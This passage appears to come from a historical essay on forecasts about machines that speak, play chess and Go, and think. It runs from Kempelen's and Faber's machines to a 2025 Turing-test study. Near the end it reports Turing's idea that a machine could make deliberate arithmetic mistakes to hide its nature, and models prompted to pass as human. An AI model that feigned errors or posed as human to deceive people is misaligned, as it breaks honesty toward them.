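Kempelen claimed that he could reproduce any French or Italian word on the spot, and listed long names including Constantinopolis and Astrakan. Long German words seldom came out clearly. He could manage only a few short phrases, such as the French for "you are my friend", because the bellows ran out of air. The writer Grimm, who saw the machine in 1783, found its voice pleasant and soft apart from a snoring *r*, and its speech much more distinct than that of Mical's heads. According to a 1784 report, Kempelen sometimes needed several attempts at a word. Riskin calls the machine only moderately successful and the phrases indistinct.

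Modern replicas partly support both opinions. Liénard built one and found that it gave only crude approximations of the vowels, except for *a* and *o*. According to Acoustics Today, a skilled operator of a reconstruction can produce whole sentences that people understand, though they sound far from natural. Kempelen's list of words is therefore believable, if the player was practised and the listener cooperative. Kempelen also thought a beginner could become admirably skilled in three weeks, which the editors of his book call optimistic.

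According to Riskin, Kempelen and his supporters described his machine less as a speaking machine than as proof that somebody could build one. This was the right claim to make, because even one limited machine that independent listeners could understand was enough to refute Desfontaines. Kempelen also confidently predicted that someone could give the machine keys like an organ's, which would make it much easier to play, and he left that task to his readers.

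### Faber's Euphonia

One of those readers was Joseph Faber, an Austrian mathematician. He built a copy of Kempelen's machine, found it hard to play by hand, and designed a new one, later known as the Euphonia, with a keyboard.

Faber replaced Kempelen's hand and funnel with a full model of the vocal tract. Six movable metal blocks formed the back of a single tube, and a tongue, a jaw and rubber lips formed the front. Vertical rods positioned each part. A grid of levers joined the rods to fourteen keys, so that one key moved several parts at once into position for one sound. Three pedals worked the bellows, the nose, and the voicing and pitch. The pedals let fourteen keys produce more than fourteen sounds, because consonants such as *p*, *b* and *m* differ mainly in voicing and in whether air escapes through the nose. Riskin's figure of seventeen keys probably includes the pedals. Springs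 made the parts glide from one position to the next, a continuous movement that Kempelen's row of pipes had lacked.

According to Ramsay's *Early Talking Automata*, Faber asked his audiences for sentences in any language, worked out the sounds in his head and played them on his machine, reportedly with a German accent. Mical's spectators had demanded something similar sixty years earlier. In London in 1846 the machine sang "God Save the Queen". *Talking Head*, in Invention & Technology, reports that spectators went from amazement to awe when the machine repeated their own phrases. One witness described a hoarse voice that seemed to come from the depths of a tomb.

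Historians give very different accounts of Faber's career. Liénard says Faber finished the machine in 1835 and showed it in European cities over some twenty years. Ramsay dates the first presentation to 1841 and describes almost continuous performances until Faber's death in 1864, after which his niece and her husband exhibited an improved version until 1887. Riskin writes that Faber could not attract attention, that his shows in New York and Philadelphia failed, and that even the showman P. T. Barnum could not make the machine a success in London. She also dates the design to the late 1840s and the first exhibition to 1844, but these dates cannot both be right.

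CAPS's *Not Mr. Edison's Talking Machine*, an article from a society of phonograph collectors, gives an account of the reception that is closer to Ramsay's. It reports that the Duke of Wellington admired Faber's Euphonia and that the novelist William Thackeray made fun of it in *Punch*. So people did notice the machine, although they may not have paid enough to make it profitable. Thackeray joked that assistants could now play clergymen's sermons on the keys. Euler had seriously proposed much the same thing for preachers with weak voices.

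The American physicist Joseph Henry saw a more practical use for the Euphonia in 1845 and 1846. His idea, as CAPS describes it, was to connect one to each end of a telegraph line to make a talking telegraph. A telegraph could carry only pulses of current, but these would be enough to work the keys of the machine at the other end. Faber later had the same idea.

Henry was right that people would send speech along a wire. Alexander Graham Bell's telephone did so in 1876, about thirty years later, but by a different method. The current in a telephone varies with the sound, so nobody has to divide the speech into keystrokes or build an artificial mouth to receive it. Bell's father saw the Euphonia in London, and it later influenced his and his son's work on artificial speech.

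### Willis on vowels and the end of copying the throat

Robert Willis, a professor of applied mechanics at Cambridge, had already questioned in 1828 whether an artificial mouth was necessary. In the passages that Riskin quotes, he complained that most people who studied vowels had looked only at the vocal organs and treated vowels as functions of the human body, when they should have studied them as part of acoustics. Any apparatus that sets the air moving in the right way will produce a vowel.

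Willis's work removed the assumption, shared by the sceptics and most builders, that speech needs a throat or a close copy of one. That assumption had led builders to spend years on leather lips and ivory glottises. After Willis, they could accept everything the sceptics had said about living tissue and still keep working on speaking machines.

Kratzenstein's tubes were early evidence for Willis's view that copying the body was unnecessary, and Ramsay gives the physical reason in *Early Talking Automata*. The lower resonances of a tube, which make one vowel sound different from another, depend on the tube's width at each point along its length and hardly at all on the fine detail, so many differently shaped tubes can give the same vowel. Copying the body could still help, though. Faber's machine followed anatomy more closely than Kempelen's and talked better, partly because a single jointed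 mouth moves from sound to sound as a real one does.

Thomas Edison's phonograph of 1877 recorded the vibrations of the air as a groove and used the groove to reproduce them. It had no lungs or tongue, and Edison did not need to know what the speaker's tongue had done, knowledge that Desfontaines had thought indispensable. According to Ramsay, the shift from simulating the organs of speech to reproducing its sound dates from this invention. But a phonograph could repeat only what somebody had already said, whereas Faber could play a sentence on his machine that he had just heard for the first time.

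In the *North American Review* in 1878, Edison listed ten uses for the phonograph, including dictating letters, making books for blind people, playing music, recording the last words of the dying, making toys and clocks talk, and preserving languages as people pronounced them. Most of these predictions came true. He was selling talking dolls by 1890, though they failed commercially, and recorded books for blind readers arrived in the 1930s. His main error was about which use would matter most, since he put dictation first and music fourth.

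Edison had an easier task than earlier forecasters because his machine already worked, and he only had to guess how people would use it. Rivarol, one of those earlier forecasters, predicted in 1783 that talking heads would preserve pronunciation for later generations. He was right that a machine would do this, but it happened almost a century later and with a completely different machine.

### From the Voder to cloned voices

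Homer Dudley and two colleagues at the Bell Telephone Company applied Willis's principle to the whole of speech in the Voder, which they finished in 1937. The company showed it to the public in 1939, in San Francisco and at the New York World's Fair. The Voder generated speech electrically, using an oscillator to make a buzz for voiced sounds and a source of random noise to make the hiss for sounds such as *s*. The operator used keys to control how much of this sound passed through in each of ten frequency bands. Four more keys and a pedal controlled the pitch, the choice between buzz and hiss, and the stops and bursts in consonants such as *p* and *t*.

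The operator used these controls to shape a spectrum, the distribution of sound energy over high and low frequencies. Liénard stresses that the controls had nothing to do with the anatomy of the vocal tract or with phonetics. This gave the operator great freedom but made the machine very hard to play. The twenty-four telephone operators who demonstrated it needed a year of intensive training before they could make it speak intelligible sentences and even sing.

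The same engineers also built the Vocoder, in which circuits replaced the operator. The circuits analysed a person's speech, extracted the control signals and used them to rebuild the speech. Bell's interest was economic, since the control signals took up less room on a line than the speech itself. Henry had proposed something similar ninety years earlier, sending instructions for making speech instead of the sound, but a person would have had to work out the instructions.

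Liénard says the Vocoder approach also had the side effect of making people wrongly regard speech synthesis as practically solved for about twenty years. Rebuilding a sentence that someone has just spoken is much easier than producing a new one from text, because the speaker has already supplied the timing, stress and melody, which a program reading text aloud has to work out. From the early 1950s researchers tried both explicit rules for how sounds follow one another and stored segments of speech. Using stored segments brought back Kempelen's problem of how to join sounds made separately.

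Present systems learn from large collections of recorded speech how one sound passes into the next, so designers no longer write rules for joining sounds. These systems can read out any text and can imitate a person's voice from a short sample. A cloned voice can sound like a particular person, as the phonograph could, and also say new sentences, as the Euphonia could.

### How the speech forecasts turned out

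Almost all the forecasts in the table below are undated claims about what was possible. The lag is the time until each claim was settled, and a long lag does not mean the forecast was late. For a claim that something was impossible, the lag ends with the first machine that disproved it. Only Montmignon's forecast can fairly be called late, because he expected success before long.

The lag also depends on what counts as speech. Desfontaines's "never" held for 33 years if Darwin's own report of four words is enough, and for 45 if an outside witness must confirm the words, as Grimm did for Kempelen's machine in 1783. It held for 103 years if the machine must repeat any sentence an audience proposes, as Faber's did from 1841. The table uses 1783 for words and 1841 for whole speeches. It covers only the production of speech, since a person chose the words for every machine up to the Voder.

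The sceptics knew more about anatomy than the optimists did, but their forecasts were wrong because they misjudged what the task required. Kempelen's early pessimism was wrong for a different reason. He correctly saw that he could not join consonants to vowels with the method he had, but he assumed that there was no other method. The optimists were mostly right about what machines would do, but much less reliable about how they would do it.

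| Forecast | Reason | Outcome | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodart, about 1700: nobody can imitate the voice | It comes from constrictions of the glottis | Wrong: Kratzenstein's vowels, 1780 | About 80 |
| Fontenelle, about 1700: imitation is out of reach | Nature has materials that people lack | Wrong: Kratzenstein's vowels, 1780 | About 80 |
| Desfontaines, 1738: no machine will ever produce articulate speech | Nobody can know exactly what the speech organs do | Wrong: Kempelen's machine, 1783 | 45 |
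| Le Cat, 1744: an artificial man will speak | He planned to reproduce all the operations of the body | Right about speech, 1783; nobody has built the whole body | 39 for speech |
| La Mettrie, 1747: a talking machine is possible | It needs only more skill than the flute player | Right: Kempelen's machine, 1783 | 36 |
| Euler, 1761: perhaps vowels, then words, then speeches | The builder has only to follow nature | Right: 1780, 1783 and 1841 | 19, 22 and 80 |
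| Kempelen, 1769: nobody can join consonants to vowels | It seemed too difficult | Wrong: he did it himself by 1783 | 14 |
| Court de Gébelin, 1770s: the movements of speech occur only in living bodies | They need living tissue | Wrong as an argument against artificial speech, 1783 | About 10 |
| Rivarol, 1783: talking heads will preserve pronunciation | A machine can repeat the same sounds for centuries | Right about the use, wrong about the machine: phonograph, 1877 | 94 |
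| Montmignon, 1785: machines will before long pronounce every sound | Mical's heads were close to completion | Right about the capability, wrong about the timing: Faber, 1841 | 56 |
| Kempelen, 1791: a speaking machine can have a keyboard | Keys could replace the player's hands | Right: Faber, 1841 | 50 |
| Willis, 1828: vowels do not need vocal organs | They belong to acoustics | Right: Kratzenstein's tubes had already shown it, and the Voder extended it to all speech in 1939 | None for vowels, 111 for all speech |
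| Henry, 1845: the telegraph can carry speech | Pulses can work the keys of a speaking machine | Right about the capability, wrong about the method: telephone, 1876 | 31 |
| Edison, 1878: ten uses for the phonograph | The machine already worked | Mostly right, wrong about which would matter most | About 10 to 55 |

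## The hoax chess automaton and later forecasts about chess and Go

Kempelen's speaking machine did speak, but his more famous invention, a chess-playing figure of 1769, had a man inside. According to *Edgar Allan Poe and Baron von Kempelen's Chess-Playing Automaton* (Evans, 1939), Kempelen was watching a Frenchman's magnetic experiments in Vienna when he told the Empress Maria Theresa that he could make something far more surprising. Six months later he had built a figure in Turkish dress, seated behind a wooden chest with a chessboard on top. The Turk, as people called it, moved the pieces with its left hand and rapped on the chest if its opponent broke the rules. In Paris it beat Benjamin Franklin and lost to the celebrated players Philidor and Légal. After Kempelen's death his son sold it to Johann Maelzel, a Bavarian mechanic, who showed it in Britain and the United States.

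Vaucanson's flute player played tunes that pegs had fixed in advance, but the Turk had to respond to its opponent's moves. If the Turk had been a genuine machine, it would have shown that a mechanism could do something people regarded as reasoning. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at first fully accepted the Turk as genuine, as a later encyclopaedia article, *Automaton*, complained.

### How the hidden operator worked

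The chest was about three and a half feet long, two feet deep and two and a half feet high. J. K. Mitchell, a Philadelphia doctor who eventually owned the Turk, left an explanation that Evans reprints, along with corrections by George Allen, a professor who had known Maelzel. With Allen's corrections, the routine went like this:

1. Maelzel opened a small cupboard full of wheels and held a candle behind it. The operator was sitting in the larger compartment next to it, on a low seat that slid along greased rails.
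2. Maelzel locked the back of the cupboard, walked round to the front and pulled out a long drawer. Meanwhile the operator slid behind the wheels.
3. Maelzel opened the larger compartment, now almost empty. The drawer was much shallower than it looked, so the operator's legs fitted in the space behind it.
4. Maelzel turned the whole chest round with its front doors swinging open, then closed everything and pretended to wind up the machine.

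The operator could not see the board above him during the game. The chessmen contained magnets, and a small iron disk hung on a lever under each square. When the opponent moved a piece, the disk under its old square dropped and swung, and the disk under its new square rose. The operator repeated the move on his own pegged board and chose a reply. He then put the point of a pantograph, a set of jointed rods that copies a movement, into the matching hole on his board, which moved the Turk's hand to the right square. Twisting the pantograph slightly opened the hand's fingers.

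### What Willis and Poe could infer from outside

Years before his work on vowels, Robert Willis (1821), in *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player*, tried to work out from the outside how the Turk worked. Edgar Allan Poe did the same in an essay for the Southern Literary Messenger in April 1836, later reprinted in *The Works of Edgar Allan Poe, Volume 4*. Both concluded that the chest contained a person. Their evidence varied in quality:

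| Observation | Conclusion | How good the step was |
|---|---|---|
| Willis: the key seemed to make the same number of turns each time, whether the Turk had made 63 moves since the last winding or none | The key drove nothing | Sound, because a spring or weight runs down with use |
| Willis: Maelzel displayed the wheels at rest and hid them when they were supposed to be moving | The wheels were for show | Good, though an honest inventor might also have kept secrets |
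| Willis: Maelzel often stood far from the chest during play | He was not working it by wires or magnets | Sound for the devices that people had suggested |
| Willis: nearly half the chest was out of sight when spectators thought they could see all of it | A grown man could hide there | Sound, but it showed only that the trick was possible |
| Poe: Maelzel's assistant Schlumberger was never visible during a game, and the shows in Richmond stopped while he was ill | Poe left this to the reader | Strong, and Schlumberger was in fact the operator |
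| Poe: the Turk did not move at regular intervals | It was not a pure machine | Weak, because a machine can wait for its opponent |
| Poe: the Turk played left-handed | The man inside was using his right hand, reaching across his chest | Weak: Evans reports that others blamed a mistake in construction |

Willis gave the hidden space behind the drawer as 14 inches deep, 8 inches high and 3 feet 11 inches long. Poe gave the length of the entire box as 3 feet 6 inches. Unless Maelzel had altered the chest in between, at least one of them was wrong, but a man could fit inside by either set of figures.

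Poe also described an experiment. The cloth over the Turk's left shoulder stirred about two seconds before the Turk moved. If the opponent took back his last move at that moment, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had his back turned and had changed nothing on the Turk's board. Poe inferred that someone who could see the opponent's table was controlling the figure. The result would be good evidence against clockwork, but it is hard to reconcile with Mitchell's account, in which the operator sat in a closed box and followed only the board above his head. The operator may have heard something, or the test may have worked less neatly than Poe claimed.

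Both writers wrongly thought the operator watched the game through the cloth on the Turk's chest. Poe had rejected magnets because Maelzel would let anyone leave a powerful lodestone on the box. That was a fair test of the theory that a magnet drove the arm, but it didn't rule out magnets that showed the operator where the pieces were. Joseph von Racknitz, in Dresden, had guessed this use of magnets in 1789, but he was wrong about where the operator hid. In 1834, two years before Poe's essay, a French magazine had published an explanation based on information from Mouret, a former operator.

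### Their arguments about all machines

Willis and Poe used theoretical arguments as well as physical evidence. Willis argued that the movements of any mechanism are "necessarily limited and uniform", so it could not adapt to the changing circumstances of a game. Poe compared the Turk with the calculating machine of the English mathematician Charles Babbage. In the part of his essay that batgirl reproduces in *E. A. Poe and the Turk*, he pointed out that each step of a calculation follows from the one before, so a builder can arrange wheels to carry out the steps in order, but no chess move follows necessarily from the last. Poe thought this made it possible to prove mathematically that a mind controlled the Turk.

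A chess machine doesn't need to know the opponent's move in advance. It can wait for the move, use the new position as input and calculate a reply. The position can determine that reply as strictly as the numbers in a sum determine the total.

Poe's other argument from principle was that a true machine would always win, whereas the Turk sometimes lost. He reasoned that once an inventor could make a machine play chess, extending the same principle would let it win a game, and extending it further would let it win every game. He thought it highly improbable that anyone would leave such a machine unfinished. Chess is finite, so a machine that could calculate every possibility to the end would play perfectly. But Poe assumed that winning every game was no harder in principle than winning one, and he ignored how much calculation it would take. Twentieth-century chess programs lost to strong players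 for decades because they could examine only a tiny fraction of the possible moves and replies.

Neither man needed a claim about all machines to show that the Turk was a fake, and exposing it could not show that a genuine chess machine was impossible. *Automaton* reports that its writer had once caught a showman with a fraudulent writing figure, and had since suspected imposture in any automaton that seemed to vary its motions according to circumstances. This rule correctly identified the Turk as a fake, but it would also have led him to reject the first real chess machine.

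### Babbage and Torres Quevedo

Babbage thought a machine could play any game of skill. He reportedly lost to the Turk in 1819 (Communications of the ACM). Later, while working on his Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that he never finished, he asked people of all ages and classes whether such games required human reason. Almost all said yes. A few who knew some mathematics accepted that a machine might play in principle, but insisted that nobody could build one because even simple games have too many combinations.

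Babbage answered the objection from principle by arguing that the machine only had to find the best move in whatever position it faced. After the opponent replied, it could repeat the procedure from the new position. It would check whether the position was legal, whether someone had already won, whether it could win at once, and whether it had to stop the opponent from winning. Then it would look for a move that created two winning threats. If it found none, it would have to look three or more moves ahead.

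He was too optimistic about the combinations. He allowed a hundred moves on each side for the longest game of chess and found that the Engine could represent far more combinations than he needed. But the machine also needs time to examine them. A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, so the next two moves by each side can go about 35⁴, or 1.5 million, different ways. Each further move by either side multiplies that number by about 35.

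For noughts and crosses the numbers were manageable, and Babbage sketched a machine. If two moves were equally good, the machine would try to make both, so he had it count the games it had won and choose one move if the total was even and the other if it was odd. An observer might watch for a long time without discovering the rule, so behaviour that looked like free choice could come from a fixed mechanism. The Spectator took a different view in July 1864, treating the project as an illustration of exactly where automatic and human intelligence differ.

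Babbage hoped to pay for the Analytical Engine by exhibiting game-playing figures of two children, with a cock that crowed for the winner. He gave up the plan after asking about other exhibitions. He learned that a German talking machine, probably Faber's Euphonia, had been a complete commercial failure, and that the greatest success of recent years was the dwarf General Tom Thumb.

The Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built the first real chess automaton. IEEE Computer Society's *Leonardo Torres y Quevedo* dates it to 1911. The historian Herbert Bruderer, writing in Communications of the ACM, gives 1912 and says that Torres showed it in Paris in 1914. It played king and rook against a lone king, an ending that the side with the rook can always win. The machine sensed the pieces electrically and moved its own with a mechanical arm. Torres built its six-part procedure out of levers,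 gears and relays. The machine always won, but it could play only this ending, which is simple enough for a few rules to cover.

According to a 1915 account in *Scientific American*, Torres claimed that people needed to define more clearly where thought is really necessary, because an automaton could do many things that they usually classed with thought. The account did not claim that his machine could think. The machine supported Torres's claim, but it did not show that the same method would work for the rest of chess.

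### Dated forecasts about chess

Electronic computers made it possible to program a whole game of chess, and forecasters began to give dates. Simon's ten-year forecast of 1957 had already failed when John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and one of the founders of AI research, made a similar one in August 1968. *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982) describes how McCarthy lost a friendly game to David Levy, the Scottish champion, at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy then said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong, and Donald Michie, the host, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet. Other researchers joined later, raising the total to £1,250.

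The bet named an opponent and a deadline, so nobody had to argue about what counted as playing well. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying that no program was good enough to make a formal match worthwhile until 1977. In 1978 he played Chess 4.7, which ran on a mainframe computer in Toronto. The Chessprogramming wiki records that he drew the first game, won the next two and lost the fourth. He then won the fifth game and the bet.

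In 1973, Levy predicted that he would win the bet even if it were extended by ten years. He was right, though only just. He beat the program Cray Blitz in 1984 but lost to Deep Thought, a machine from Carnegie Mellon University, in December 1989, twenty-one years after the bet rather than the ten McCarthy had predicted. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Levy had not played seriously for more than ten years by then.

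In the same passage, Levy was tempted to speculate that no program would become an International Master before 2000, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. He reasoned that the field had made little conceptual progress in more than two decades. But in 1988 Deep Thought beat a grandmaster, a player with a higher title, in a tournament. Levy may have been right about the lack of conceptual progress, but he wrongly assumed that programs needed new concepts to get much better. Faster searching was still to improve them a great deal.

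The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* reports that a panel at a computing conference in 1984 could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human chess player, as one did thirteen years later.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program might one day beat anyone at chess, but he expected such a program to have general intelligence and a temperament to match. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, quotes the reply Hofstadter imagined it giving when invited to play: "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." The best programs of the time played like good amateurs, and Hofstadter thought that beating the top players would require the abilities that people use outside chess.

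### How Deep Blue won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997. It could do nothing except play chess. It chose moves mainly by searching through possible continuations. It tried each of its legal moves, then each possible reply, and so on to a chosen depth. It scored the position at the end of each continuation for material, king safety and other features. Then it worked backwards, assuming that the opponent would always choose the reply that was worst for the program, and played the move with the best guaranteed score.

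Programs save much of this work by pruning. If one reply already makes a move worse than an alternative, the program can drop the move without examining the other replies. When it examines the best moves first, each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 6, the square root of 35, instead of 35. Greater speed therefore bought greater depth:

| Machine | Positions per second | Playing strength |
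|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, 1988 | About 700,000 | First machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
| Deep Thought 2, early 1990s | 3 to 5 million | About 200 rating points below Kasparov, enough to score roughly a quarter of the points against him |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | About 200 million | Beat Kasparov in a match |

Deep Blue was nearly 300 times as fast as Deep Thought. With ideal pruning, that extra speed would let it search about three half-moves deeper, a large gain because a tactic may depend on a single half-move. Kasparov examined two positions a second, according to *A Gamut of Games* (Schaeffer, 2001).

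In addition to speed, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built Deep Blue, credit a complex evaluation function, a database of grandmaster games and search extensions, which follow critical lines further than others. People had put chess knowledge into the machine by hand. Deep Blue needed no general intelligence because the rules of chess are fixed, both players can see everything that matters, and a rough score for a position is quick to calculate. A deep enough search can correct many of the errors in that score.

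Hofstadter had based his forecast on how people play chess. People do use general abilities to play, but a machine can achieve the same result in a different way, as the builders of speaking machines had already found. In 2014 Hofstadter said he had been "dead wrong".

Davis had made a deeper version of his point after Kasparov beat an earlier Deep Blue in 1996. He argued that Kasparov won by stepping outside the game, working out where the program was weak and exploiting it. He added that this power of abstraction would remain immensely valuable even if a later machine won at chess. That may well be true, but chess programs' lack of this power is no reason to expect them to lose.

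The Turk's admirers had credited clockwork with a hidden man's moves. Kasparov made the opposite mistake when he thought he saw a mind in one of Deep Blue's moves. According to the Science History Institute's *Thinking Machines*, the program had failed to settle on a best move, and a safeguard made it play one at random.

### Why Go fell earlier than experts expected

Go is much harder to search than chess. Two players place stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory, with about 250 legal moves in a typical position. Counting pieces gives a chess program a useful first estimate of who is ahead, but in Go the value of a stone can depend on others far across the board. Making Deep Blue faster would not have solved the problem of judging who is ahead in Go. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans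 at Go.

Go programs improved quickly after 2006, when researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search. A program using this method judges a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end, rather than by applying hand-written rules, and spends more of its time on the moves that win most often. One measure of progress was the handicap, the number of extra stones a program needed at the start to beat a professional. It fell from nine in a well-known 2008 game to four in 2013, and was still four in 2014. That year Rémi Coulom, who had helped introduce the method and had written one of the strongest programs, told *Wired* that winning without a handicap might take another ten years, though he added that he did not like making predictions.

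AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. DeepMind kept the result private until January 2016, so anyone who said at the end of 2015 that mastery of Go was still a decade away was making that forecast after the main obstacle had been overcome. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1.

AlphaGo kept the tree search but added neural networks, programs that adjust millions of numerical settings to fit examples. One network learned to suggest promising moves from about 30 million positions in human games, and a version of it improved by playing against itself. Another learned from these self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position. The networks supplied judgement that nobody had managed to write down as rules. With them, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui while examining thousands of times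 fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

Nobody could have foreseen this from the record of handicap games, because the programs in those games did not use neural networks. Even so, a forecast of a decade was cautious given that record. The handicap had fallen by five stones in five years, and at that rate the last four would have gone by about 2018, although the last few might well have been harder to remove and the handicap had not fallen between 2013 and 2014. Progress in neural networks was a better clue. They had improved rapidly at recognising images since 2012, and in December 2014 Chris Maddison and three colleagues reported a network that picked the same move as an expert 55% of the time. It beat a traditional Go program in 97% of games without searching ahead.

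## Arguments that a machine could never speak, create or think

Poe's argument from principle concerned only chess. Two centuries earlier, Descartes had claimed in *Discourse on the method* (1637) that no machine could hold a conversation or cope with everything that happens in an ordinary life. Later writers argued that a machine could not originate anything, match a human mathematician or deal with the vagueness of everyday situations. None of these writers set a date, and some were also discussing understanding or feeling, which a machine's performance may not reveal.

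### Descartes on conversation

Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, unlike the later writers who thought nobody could imitate the throat. He even allowed that its words might be suitable when somebody touched it. It might ask what the person wanted if touched in one place, and cry out that it was hurt if touched in another. But he thought it could never arrange words in different ways to answer whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. He also thought a machine might do many things as well as people or better, but would always fail at others.

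Descartes gave one argument for both claims:

1. Reason is a universal instrument, which people can use on any occasion.
2. A machine acts only through the arrangement of its parts, and needs a particular arrangement for each particular action.
3. Life presents too many different situations for any machine to contain enough arrangements.
4. So a machine will sooner or later meet a situation it cannot handle.

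Descartes called such a machine "morally impossible", which then meant impossible for practical purposes. He argued that speech organs were not the difficulty, since parrots can pronounce words without showing that they understand them, while people born deaf and mute invent signs. Faber's Euphonia does not contradict his argument, because Faber had to choose every word it spoke.

The argument depends on its second step, which is accurate for Vaucanson's flute player but not for a computer. A computer stores its instructions in memory and can replace them, so the same parts can do different work from one moment to the next. The number of possible arrangements grows much faster than the number of parts. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) calculated that a hundred sheets of paper, each with fifty lines of thirty digits, can hold 10^150,000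 combinations. This removes Descartes's reason for thinking the machine impossible, but somebody still has to find the arrangements that produce sensible answers.

His claim about language can be tested if it means that no machine will reply to arbitrary remarks as aptly as an ordinary adult. It held for more than 350 years, but language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to produce more text, can now reply that well in writing. His claim about versatility has lasted longer because it covers physical action as well as talk, and no machine yet handles the full range of practical situations that a person does.

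### Lovelace on originating anything

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace translated an Italian engineer's paper on Babbage's Analytical Engine and added long notes. In the last note she wrote that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do whatever "we know how to order it to perform". *Ada Lovelace* (2012), a notebook that reprints the note, shows that she was warning readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. The longer passage in Libarynth's *The Analytical Engine* includes her seldom-quoted prediction that putting mathematics into a form the Engine could use would throw new light on the mathematics itself.

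Lovelace explained in an earlier note in *Notes by the Translator* why the Engine might do more than arithmetic. Punched cards, an idea from the Jacquard loom, specified its operations, and the numbers went in separately. The same operations could therefore act on things other than numbers, if people could express the relations between those things in a suitable form. If they could do this for harmony and composition, the Engine might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any length and complexity.

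Her two views were consistent because she thought of composing as following rules that people had supplied. Her musical forecast came true in the twentieth century, when programmers gave computers rules of harmony and had them compose. Many current programs learn from existing music instead, so nobody has to state the rules first.

Whether a machine can originate anything depends on what counts as originating, and Turing answered two versions of the objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow from what others taught them or from well-known principles. The second, which he called better, was that a machine can never take people by surprise. He wrote that machines often surprised him, partly because he calculated carelessly. His more general reply was that people wrongly assume they know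 all the consequences of a fact as soon as they know the fact. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict from its replies how it would answer a number it had not yet received.

AlphaGo is a stronger case because its programmers told it how to learn but could not have told it which moves to play against Lee Sedol. Lovelace's sentence is false if "know how to order" means that people must already know how to produce the result. It is still true if ordering a machine to learn counts, but then we can't infer much from it about what the machine will be able to do.

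Someone can still credit the programmer with everything a machine produces, however new, and nothing the machine does could refute that claim. Turing expected this reply and thought it turned the dispute into one about consciousness.

### Turing's game and the objections to it

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper he describes a computer playing against a man, which is closer to how researchers now run the test.

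Typing keeps the machine's voice and appearance out of the contest. It also allows deceit. In one of Turing's imagined exchanges, the player takes thirty seconds over an addition and gets the answer wrong by 100. Turing does not comment on the error, but he later says a machine could make deliberate arithmetic mistakes to avoid giving itself away.

Besides Lovelace's objection, he answered eight others. Those from mathematical logic and from consciousness are the most serious, and he dealt with the remaining six more briefly:

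| Objection | Turing's reply |
|---|---|
| Thinking belongs to an immortal soul | God could give a soul to an elephant or a machine if he chose |
| Thinking machines would be too dreadful | People who say this need consolation rather than a refutation |
| A machine will never be kind, learn from experience, fall in love and so on | People are generalising from the machines they have seen, most of which had very little storage |
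| Nerves work continuously and digital computers work in steps | A computer can still give the right sort of answers, so the interrogator could not exploit the difference |
| No set of rules covers everything a person should do | People may follow no complete set of rules and still obey natural laws, as a machine does |
| People may have telepathy | Put the players in a "telepathy-proof room" |

Turing's reply to the claim that no machine could be kind or fall in love explains why many "never" forecasts fail. The forecasters mistook the limits of existing machines for limits of all machines. The reply doesn't show that any particular limit will disappear, and Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his own view.

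### Turing's forecast for the year 2000

In 1950, Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits to play the imitation game well. He predicted that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions. He also expected that by the end of the century educated people would speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

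Turing based his storage figure on estimates of the brain's capacity, which ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He favoured the lower estimates, and thought that most of the capacity held visual impressions, which a player who only typed could do without. He believed that computers were probably fast enough already, because some of their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

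The remaining problem was programming. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people could produce 10^9 digits in fifty years if they worked every day and threw nothing away (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000 is about 1.1 billion). He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a simple program, like the mind of a child, and then teaching it. Rewards would make the program more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments would make it less likely. He had tried teaching one such "child machine", but said his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

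In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported a close modern equivalent of the game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge held two text conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a program, and then said which was the person. The researchers instructed two of the models to adopt a humanlike persona. They also included ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly rephrases the user's remarks as questions.

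| System | Judges took it for the person | Judges were right | Within Turing's 70%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | 27% | Yes |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 56% | 44% | Yes |
| ELIZA | 23% | 77% | No |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% | 79% | No |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they chose the real people. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a peer-reviewed version of the study in 2026. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says that well-prompted models can show human "tone, directness, humor and fallibility". Turing had expected fallibility to come naturally to a machine that learned.

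The parts of his forecast did not all turn out the same way:

| Term | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In about fifty years | Wrong: the first controlled three-party result to meet the target came after 75 years |
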